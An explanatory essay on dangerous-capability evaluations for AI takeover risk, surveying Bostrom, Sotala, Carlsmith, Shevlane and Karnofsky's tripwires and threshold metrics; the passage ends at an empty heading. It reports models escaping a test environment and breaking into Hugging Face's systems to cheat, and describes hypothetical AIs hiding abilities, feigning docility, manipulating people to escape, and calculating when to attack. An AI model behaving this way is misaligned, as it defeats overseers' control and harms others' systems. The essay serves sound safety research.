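# Measuring the skills an AI would need to take over: hacking, economic manipulation, propaganda and others

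## Why do arguments about AI catastrophe need named skills?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over outcomes that humans controlled before. Whether to worry about one depends on whether an AI system would ever try to take over and whether it could succeed. The field of dangerous-capability evaluation studies the second question. Testers at AI companies, research groups and government institutes give AI systems tasks such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far the systems get.

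The argument behind this testing usually starts from a general premise about how powerful AI could become. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that if advanced AI systems were for some reason aimed at defeating humanity, they could succeed, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside the question of why they would want to.

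Suppose a company builds an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They would earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. This argument relies on the copies' numbers and coordination, and doesn't require any single copy to be cleverer than a clever human.

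This premise may well be right, but it is hard to apply to a particular model. Someone at an AI company deciding whether to release a finished system can't tell from it which human-like skills the system would need, or how good at them it would have to be. Karnofsky is general on purpose, since his point is that humans should not count on any one method, such as switching off servers, to stop a large population of AIs. His argument relies on no particular route to power, so it is hard to refute by blocking one route, and hard to test for the same reason.

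### AGI, superintelligence, transformative AI

The most common term for the kind of AI that worries people is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most." Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, complained in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that people read phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in wildly different ways. She was responding to a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not manage a profitable vending machine, but she did not think this was the most interesting thing to argue about, and she tries to avoid the term.

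The dispute over whether AGI has arrived flared up again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AI met some older definitions years ago, but by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. More data will not settle this sort of dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls that when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

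The term "human-level" is no better defined. Humans differ enormously in schooling, talent and tools, and there is no agreement on which tasks to compare or how much time and resources to allow. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made AGI testable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which borrows a psychological theory of human intelligence, divides cognition into ten areas and adds up a score. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. The total is a real measurement but a poor guide to danger, because it doesn't show how capable a system is in each area. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory, and would then have a kind of amnesia. A system with a mediocre total but an extraordinary ability to break into computers would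 be more troubling. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities may well come before AGI under any definition.

The term "superintelligence," meaning ability vastly beyond that of humans, has the same problem as "human-level," and it also sets too high a threshold for concern. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superintelligence, so if it is sound, anyone who waits for evidence of superintelligence before worrying will have waited too long.

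"Transformative AI" has a different problem. The term covers AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a system can only be identified as transformative after it has had those effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely, and finally society measurably changes. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. A model that has never left its developer's servers would not yet count as transformative, even though it might be able to break out of them.

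These choices of wording strongly affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference, since automating all labour also requires employers to adopt the machines. But framing the question differently, even with the same definition, can shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

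Cotra argues that the choice of definition matters more as powerful AI gets closer. Later in 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects it within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast." If two definitions are met four years apart, the gap hardly matters to someone whose forecast is forty years, but it turns a forecast of two years into one of six. Cotra uses her own work as the example. She had defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and splits the single milestone into three.

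Precise definitions make forecasts about AI easier to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" more precise before anyone could prove it true or false, and then put its probability at around 6%. Cotra's preferred milestone is an AI population that could keep itself running and growing if every human suddenly died. With that milestone defined, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee can disagree about what will happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she calls it nearly imminent, while he thinks it might never happen.

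The milestone is sharp, but it can't be tested, because nobody can remove the humans to see what happens. It might also come too late to serve as a warning, since Cotra allows that AI systems might take over while still depending on people for physical work. She considered forecasting takeover directly but found that even more confusing, because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. Testers can instead measure skills, meaning capabilities narrow enough to test.

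### What a skill is, and what it leaves out

A capability is what a system can do when it tries and is well equipped, while a tendency, or propensity, is what it is inclined to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this distinction in nearly these words. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. A model may also fail at something it is able to do because some tendency distorts its decisions, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that testers have concentrated on capability and neglected such cases. For the question of whether AI could take over, capability comes first, because a system that cannot take over is safe whatever its inclinations. If it can, safety depends on its tendencies and on the precautions around it.

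It also matters whether the AI is acting alone or helping a person. Carter Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intended), because it may be obeying a malicious user. In cases of misuse, the person supplies the aim and whatever the model lacks. The natural measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better the person does with the AI than with the tools they already have. An AI acting alone has to complete the whole job, including the tedious parts and the parts where something breaks. A model might therefore be a serious danger in a criminal's hands well before it is a serious danger on its own.

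Real events do not always fit such neat categories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Humans had set the test, but the models came up with the break-in themselves as a way to get a better score.

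An actor also needs the means to use a skill. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. Expertise is one sort of rung. Money, materials, staff and access are others, and AI can add some of these but not all. Propaganda, for example, needs an audience. In one biology study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work itself, which also takes hands, equipment and practice.

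Some skills bring in resources, so the distinction between the two is less reassuring when an AI acts alone. In the Cold Takes scenario, the AIs make money by trading, then recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. An AI that starts without a bank account may soon get one by persuading someone to help.

### From the premise to a pass rate

It is easiest to see what named skills buy, and what they cost, by following one of them down from the premise:

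1. AI could defeat us.
2. AI could seize computers.
3. This model can compromise a hardened network without human help.
4. This model did so in 12 runs out of 12.

The step from the first claim to the second comes from Karnofsky's own account. AIs running on servers that humans can switch off are in a weak position, so they need computers that are safe from shutdown, and one way to get them is to exploit security holes. The second claim therefore describes a recognisable kind of event that a security engineer could watch for. But it leaves out other ways of getting computers, such as paying for them, and whatever the AIs would have to do next. Skill at hacking is neither necessary for a system to be dangerous nor enough for it to defeat anyone.

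"Seize computers" is still too loose to test, because it doesn't specify whose computers or how well defended they are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made the skill testable by building a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing whole attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with strong security controls. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one has no deliberately planted route. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to see whether a model can discover and exploit a route autonomously. Observers can agree on whether a model succeeded, and because no human helps, a success bears on AI acting alone as well as on misuse. But the range represents only one company's network, and breaking into a machine doesn't show that an AI could keep control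 of it once the owners noticed.

The last step produces a number, which allows comparison across models and months. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April 2026, the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

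The number leaves out the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance in public use. Switching them off was appropriate for measuring capability, but not for estimating what an ordinary customer could do. The sample is also small. If the twelve runs are independent, a perfect record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network. Repeating the test there would provide little evidence about other networks.

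Readers would need to interpret a failure just as carefully. Results vary with the prompts, tools and time that testers give a model, so a score of zero may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers didn't do enough to bring it out.

Still, a model can fail to meet the fourth claim, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. No such result could count against the first claim. Hacking is also relatively easy to measure, because it takes place entirely on computers and success is easy to check. It is much less obvious what the equivalent of Zero Energy would be for manipulating an economy or changing what a country believes. Can anyone measure each of the skills that a takeover might need? And which of those skills matter, given that no score on the wrong one, high or low, should change how worried we are?

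## Which skills have been proposed?

The best-known list of skills for a takeover comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought a single intelligence score would not show what an AI much cleverer than humans could do. An AI with an IQ of 6,455, for example, might be good at IQ questions and not much else. He instead listed six abilities, which he called superpowers: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

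### Bostrom's six superpowers

The list is easiest to understand alongside Bostrom's takeover story. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, at first with a lot of human help. Eventually it becomes better at designing AI than they are. From then on it relies on intelligence amplification, since each improvement makes it better at making improvements, and it uses its growing ability to acquire the other five superpowers.

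Next, the AI prepares in secret. It uses strategizing to plan how to reach a distant goal against intelligent opponents, and the plan may include hiding its abilities and acting docile. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it can use social manipulation to persuade someone to connect it, or hacking to get out on its own. Once out, it also uses hacking to steal money and computing power, and economic productivity to earn money for hardware, services and influence. When it no longer needs secrecy, it strikes, perhaps with a weapon it invented through technology research.

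According to *Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014), a summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom counts these abilities as superpowers only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI could be a better hacker than any person alive and still lack the hacking superpower, if the world's security teams and their tools were collectively better. It could also lose the superpower without getting any worse, because everyone else improved. It is hard to imagine a test that compares one system with everyone else combined, short of an actual takeover attempt.

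Bostrom sets the bar this high because he imagines one AI acting against the whole world, but he doesn't think it would need every skill at that level. He retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs molecular machinery, orders the ingredients by post and gets someone to mix them. The design work takes a superpower, but Bostrom points out that finding a gullible person online and talking them into following simple instructions does not. The strategy is also only human-level, since a human thought up the plan.

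Bostrom also doubted that the skills could be neatly separated. An AI built only for engineering would have to interpret what its users wanted, deal with unexpected bugs and obtain materials, so it might need broad abilities to be a superb engineer.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Bostrom observes that slightly better minds gave humans an enormous advantage over other animals, which suggests that much better minds would bring far more power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed this inference in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that brains grew much more in the long period before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligent machine to a human to be roughly like that of a human to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to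 a mouse?" Elephants have far bigger brains than mice, but mice get along perfectly well.

Other people had similar doubts. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stall AI research, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is far more worried about AI than Davis but grants part of the point, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

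Rob Bensinger answered Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He says the argument doesn't need a general link between intelligence and power. People can state it in terms of programming ability and a set of specific reasoning abilities, without using the word "intelligence". This is the best reply to Davis, because a model's ability to break into well-defended networks matters whether or not cleverness makes animals powerful.

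Bensinger also thinks the gap could be far wider than the one between elephants and mice. Bostrom had estimated that it is physically possible to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. A group of AI scientists with only that advantage could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine would get there eventually. But Bostrom was worried about an opponent that could save that much time. Bensinger accepts that thinking is sometimes not the slow part. If a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, the AI has to wait while someone builds it, and humans can watch what is going on.

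Bensinger and Davis each tell a story about a time traveller. Bensinger's goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology he wants, and could plausibly come to dominate the age. Davis's, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), is a genius of 2019 who arrives in a Neolithic village, where the villagers "can kill him no matter how intelligent he is." Both stories could be true, because Davis's traveller has only what is in his head. The disagreement is then about how quickly an AI could turn what it knows into money, machines and allies.

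Davis's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. Someone who puts persuasion on a list of dangerous skills has to show that being ten times better at it brings much more influence, and hacking may differ from persuasion in this respect. Bostrom explains what each superpower would be useful for, but he doesn't measure how much power any of them brings.

Some of Davis's other views look less plausible now. In 2019 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI across the board within fifty years, and that he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it, which models now do routinely. His argument about the Neolithic villagers doesn't depend on that forecast. In the same interview he said that a very dangerous machine was possible "with very limited intelligence," and gave the example of cheap robots that copy themselves, like the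 rabbits that overran Australia. If he is right, Bostrom's threshold is too high to be useful as a warning.

### Sotala and Carlsmith lower the bar

Kaj Sotala takes the risk of an AI catastrophe more seriously than Davis does, but he also thought the bar was too high. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), he argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. For example, it might destroy most of humanity and itself along with it. Sotala therefore looks at what an AI would need to put society at risk of ten million deaths or more.

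For that, he argues, an AI would only have to attack well enough in some crucial domain to overcome existing defences. He gives biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as three plausible examples. One skill can also help with another. A manipulative AI could recruit people with the skills it lacks, and a hacker could find material for blackmail. Persuading one person might be enough if that person were a head of state.

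Sotala doesn't think that any of this requires superhuman ability, and he points to what humans have already done. Malware disconnected three substations in Ukraine and left about half the homes in a region of roughly 1.3 million people without power. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks the values of the people in key positions have prevented the worst so far. These examples are persuasive about the skill required, but less so about how easy a catastrophe would be. The Soviet programme had a state behind it, and Sotala himself notes that no cyberattack had yet directly killed anyone, let alone ten million people.

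He also explains why no fixed level of skill can mark the point at which an AI would turn hostile. In a simple model that he takes from Carl Shulman, a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its estimate of the chance that the attack works and U is the value it expects from each outcome. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth 0. If going on cooperating is worth 90, it will attack only when it thinks its chance is better than 90%. If it expects humans to shut it down anyway, cooperation may be worth only 10, and then a chance just above 10% is enough. The AI's goals matter for the choice of weapon too. An AI that wants living people to be happy can't very well release a plague, so it would need subtler methods that may take more skill.

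Carlsmith uses a different standard, "advanced capability," which he applies to systems that "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world. His argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 has six premises, and the first is that people will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost. His introduction gives the examples of scientific research, engineering, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. His fuller definition adds hacking.

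Comparing AI with the best humans, rather than with all humans combined, fits the kind of takeover he has in mind. He allows that many systems might seek power and that their efforts might add up, and he does not assume that one AI comes to dominate. He also counts several smaller systems as one if together they can carry out the tasks with almost no human help.

Carlsmith separates these abilities from two other properties. The systems he describes also make and carry out plans, and they have "strategic awareness," meaning they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Such an AI could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. Bostrom's strategizing partly overlaps with these properties, but the separation is useful because a model might be a brilliant hacker on request and never form a plan of its own.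 In that case, the danger comes from whoever is making the requests.

Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise. He doesn't specify how many of the tasks a system must excel at, and he notes that different tasks bring power as society and technology change. He would rather include some harmless systems than miss a dangerous one. He hasn't heard of "a good capability threshold that is both necessary *and* sufficient," and he doubts that one exists.

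### Nine capabilities to test for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists skills for people who have to decide whether to train or release a particular model, whereas Bostrom, Sotala and Carlsmith wrote their lists to support arguments about the future. The paper's 21 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers a wider range of harms than the earlier lists, including tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, whether caused by people misusing a model or by a misaligned model.

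"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine "dangerous capabilities", several of which closely resemble Bostrom's superpowers. Cyber-offense covers finding and exploiting security holes, avoiding detection, and inserting subtle bugs into code to exploit later. Persuasion and manipulation includes getting people to believe falsehoods or act unethically. Weapons acquisition includes helping someone build a biological weapon, and AI development includes making human developers of risky AI much more productive.

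Political strategy and long-horizon planning take the place of strategizing. Political strategy is the ability to gain and use influence among many actors. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs would be a sign of it. Long-horizon planning is the ability to carry out plans with many steps that depend on each other, adapt when something goes wrong, and do this in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error.

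The other three are deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model that is good at deception can construct believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what it must not reveal. A model with situational awareness can identify that it is a model and whether it is being trained, evaluated or used. A model capable of self-proliferation could break out of the computer system it runs on, earn money, rent cloud computing and run many other AI systems.

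The table sets the four lists side by side. A dash means that the skill has no entry of its own.

| Skill | Bostrom | Sotala | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | – | – | AI development |
| Planning and strategy | Strategizing | – | Business, military and political strategy | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Social manipulation | Persuasion or manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |
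| Hacking | Hacking | Cyberwarfare | Hacking (fuller definition only) | Cyber-offense |
| Technology and weapons | Technology research | Biological warfare | Scientific research; engineering | Weapons acquisition |
| Making money | Economic productivity | – | Partly, under business strategy | Only as part of self-proliferation |
| Deception | – | – | – | Deception |
| Situational awareness | – | – | Related: strategic awareness, a separate condition | Situational awareness |
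| Self-proliferation | – | – | – | Self-proliferation |
| Level required | Substantially above the rest of civilisation combined | Enough to overcome existing defences | Above the best humans | None stated |

Every column includes hacking, which can take control of machines, and persuasion, which works through people. The rows near the bottom are not entirely new, since Bostrom's AI also hides its abilities, escapes and acquires hardware, but he treats these as uses of the six superpowers. Listing them separately makes sense for testers. A model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each, so a high level of situational awareness is a reason to treat all its other scores with more caution.

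The omission of economic productivity is harder to justify. In Sotala's chapter, money is mostly a reason for humans to hand over control, since companies keep automating more of their work to cut costs. Shevlane and colleagues mention earning revenue, for instance through online piecework or ransomware, but only as a way for a model to pay for computing power. They deliberately left out many generally useful abilities, and may have counted making money among them. Companies want their AI systems to be productive, so productivity alone is a poor warning sign. But an AI that cornered a market without copying itself would not fit neatly under any of the nine headings. Members of the 2014 reading group had already argued about such a case. One feared an AI trader that gathered trillions of dollars, and another replied that the world would shut the stock markets first.

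The required level of skill also fell. Bostrom's AI has to beat civilisation and Carlsmith's has to beat the best humans. Shevlane and colleagues describe abilities that a human expert might have, such as skilfully avoiding detection, but don't state that expert level is the bar. The level fell because the writers were worried about different events, not because anyone had found that taking over the world was easier than Bostrom thought. A model that helps a terrorist group kill tens of thousands of people can be much weaker than one that defeats everybody, so a model might have all nine capabilities to some degree and still be unable to take over.

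Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. They consider the capabilities together because the riskiest scenarios involve several, and because a user or a hired worker can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. But a tester can't use the rule to determine how "effective at shaping people's beliefs" a model has to be before its developer should hold it back. Karnofsky's tripwires and the AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to fill that gap.

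## How is a skill turned into a threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of a skill at which an AI developer has promised in advance to take stronger precautions. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such a level a tripwire. It is one half of an "if-then commitment", which says that if a model has capability X, the developer must have precautions Y in place, and must delay the model if the precautions aren't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

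The difficulty is choosing X. The companies that published the first thresholds, in 2023 and 2024, did not explain how they chose them, so Karnofsky sketched a method. He has a stake in the subject, since he is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### From a harm to a test

The method starts with a harmful outcome, such as the deliberate release of a biological weapon, and works backwards to the model. The next step is to pick an actor. Karnofsky picks someone with a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no relevant expertise. He thinks such a person could plausibly afford the work and get the materials, but wouldn't know how to do it without expert advice, which an AI might provide.

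The capability is advising this person as well as a human expert could, so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could be catastrophic. This is much more specific than "dangerous in biology." A model might know more biology than any professor and still lack it, if it could not work out why a beginner's experiment had failed.

CSIS's picture of gates and ladders helps with choosing which actor a threshold should cover. The height of a gate represents how hard an outcome is for a particular actor to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. Actors also start on different rungs of the ladder. In one recent experiment, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses. This is a new rung for a well-equipped laboratory,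 but it does little for a beginner, because the work took expert researchers, specially adapted models and a lot of laboratory screening. The same model can therefore cross a threshold written for one actor and stay well below one written for another.

CSIS also wants testers to report how much a model changes the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of an attack, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the model also helps defenders. When an AI acts alone, its level also depends on the tools, accounts and computers its developer has given it, so a change in its access can matter as much as a change in its skill.

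The next step is to design a test. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give a group of determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Karnofsky instead proposes a "limit eval" (limit evaluation), the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Amateurs would attempt safe laboratory tasks that are as difficult as the real ones, perhaps using a pathogen that can't spread between humans. He cites a Cold War precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

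Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, so testers mostly rely on proxy tests. A proxy test checks for something that a model must be able to do before it could pass the limit evaluation, such as answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods. The reasoning is:

- Any model that can pass the limit evaluation can pass the proxy test.
- This model can't pass the proxy test.
- So this model can't pass the limit evaluation.

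A failure on the proxy test is therefore reassuring, provided that the testers got the model's best performance. A pass removes that reassurance without proving that the model is dangerous. Easy tests were good enough while models kept failing them, but once a model passes, the testers need a harder one.

The first line of the argument also needs its own support. If a model is bad at recalling facts but good at looking them up during a job, a low score on a closed-book quiz would be weak evidence of how well it can do the job.

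A model that passes the limit evaluation might still lack the capability, because the real world is messier than a laboratory exercise. But the developer would have no harder practical test to run. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has crossed the tripwire, and act accordingly.

Acting on the biological tripwire means making sure that users can't trick the model into helping and that outsiders can't steal its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Both are hard, which is why the threshold is set early. Other precautions apply inside the company. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking, and that it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

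A precaution that starts only at a threshold can also come too late if the developer wrongly believes the model is below it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

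### Karnofsky's five criteria and six tripwires

Karnofsky has five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. It has a plausible threat model, meaning a believable account of how a model with this capability would put society at risk.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult precautions. If there is a cheap fix, the developer should just apply it now.
3. Without those precautions, the potential damage is very high.
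4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

For the third criterion, he looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He doesn't attach probabilities to these words. If nontrivial meant 1% and substantial meant 10%, both would come to an expected loss of $1 billion. In principle, the precautions are worth taking if

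expected damage without them − expected damage with them > cost of the precautions,

where the cost includes the benefits that people lose when a useful model is delayed or restricted. Nobody can fill in these quantities with much confidence. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough estimates, and he admits that judgement calls will always play a large part.

The damage also has to stay high after people have reacted to the first incidents. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a capability that might not qualify, because banks would respond to early cases by spending more on detection. That seems right for fraud as a harm to society, but a standard based on damage can miss a step towards a takeover. An AI that stole $50 million to rent computers would do far too little damage to count, even though the money might make everything else it did possible.

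Karnofsky ends up with six candidates.

| Tripwire: AI that can... | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Enable moderately resourced state programmes to match a well-resourced team of top weapons experts as of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts |
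| Raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Professional hackers use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new security holes, or of ways to exploit them | Security researchers use the model, and testers see whether they find more |
| Dramatically increase the effect of professional persuasion per dollar | Persuasion experts build an AI campaign and test it against traditional methods in a randomised trial |
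| Do the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress by any means | The model attempts tasks from real AI research jobs, and developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky acknowledges that the case for these six is uneven. The COVID-19 pandemic cost trillions of dollars in lost output, so a biological attack could easily pass his damage test. He thinks the case for very high damage from hacking is probably weaker than for some of the other risks. NotPetya, the malware attack he uses as a benchmark, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, and in many years there has been no such attack. He doesn't estimate the dollar cost of a manipulated election.

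Most of the tripwires also describe an AI that helps people, though Karnofsky does consider AI systems that seek power for themselves. He says, for example, that a big advance in professional persuasion could be an early sign that such a system might manipulate its developer's employees into helping it get around security measures. But he lists planning, coordination and evading human oversight as further possibilities, not among the six tripwires, even though he expects them to matter most when an AI is acting against its makers. The six don't include making money either.

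### Putting a number on "dramatically"

Several of the tripwires depend on the word "dramatically." Karnofsky's footnotes give illustrative figures where a tripwire needs a number, and he expects each company to adjust them to the risk it will tolerate. But each figure also has to be measured on some scale, and the choice of scale can change which models cross the threshold.

The simplest scale is the pass rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A threshold based on it should also specify how many attempts the actor gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

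1 − (1 − p)^m.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is the relevant one for a criminal who can keep trying from a safe distance, while the 10% figure is relevant for an AI that humans would shut down after its first failed escape.

Testers can also compare a model with people. One way is to place it between beginners and experts:

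relative score = (model − beginners) / (experts − beginners).

If beginners average 20 points, experts 60 and the model 50, its relative score is 0.75. A score above 1 means the model beats the experts' average. The score depends on who the experts are, and it should depend on cost too. Karnofsky counts the AI research tripwire as met only if the total cost is similar, comparing the model's computing costs with human salaries. No company could multiply its workforce with a model that did an engineer's work at fifty times an engineer's salary.

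For uplift, testers compare the success rate of people who have the model, p₁, with that of a control group, p₀. They can report the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the odds ratio:

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The same odds ratio can correspond to very different increases in success rate. With an odds ratio of 4.7, as in the biology study that CSIS cites, a success rate of 1% would rise to about 4.5%, and a success rate of 50% would rise to about 82%. Both cases would count equally under a threshold stated as an odds ratio, although the second adds 32 successes per hundred people and the first adds fewer than four.

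For persuasion, Karnofsky prefers effect per dollar. The improvement from AI is then

(effect of AI campaign / its cost) / (effect of ordinary campaign / its cost).

Suppose an ordinary campaign spends $100,000 to change 500 votes, or $200 per vote, and an AI campaign spends $20,000 to change 400, or $50 per vote. The AI campaign is four times as cost-effective, but it has changed fewer votes. It would be more dangerous if another $80,000 kept changing votes at $50 each, but not if it had already reached everyone it could persuade.

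Finally, there is the time horizon, which METR uses to track how long a job AI systems can handle alone. Testers measure how long each of many tasks takes a skilled human and record whether the model completes it. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (ln t − ln h))) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

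Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

A model with h = 4 hours and b = 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is only one hour, and its 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. A second model with the same h but b = 2 would have an 80% horizon of two hours. The two models would rank equally on a threshold set at 50%, but the second would rank higher on one set at 80%. The higher success rate is more relevant when a mistake would expose the whole operation.

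A developer can also use time horizons to estimate roughly how long it has to prepare. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every few months. If the doubling time were four months, the horizon would grow from four hours to sixteen in eight months.

### How the companies word their thresholds

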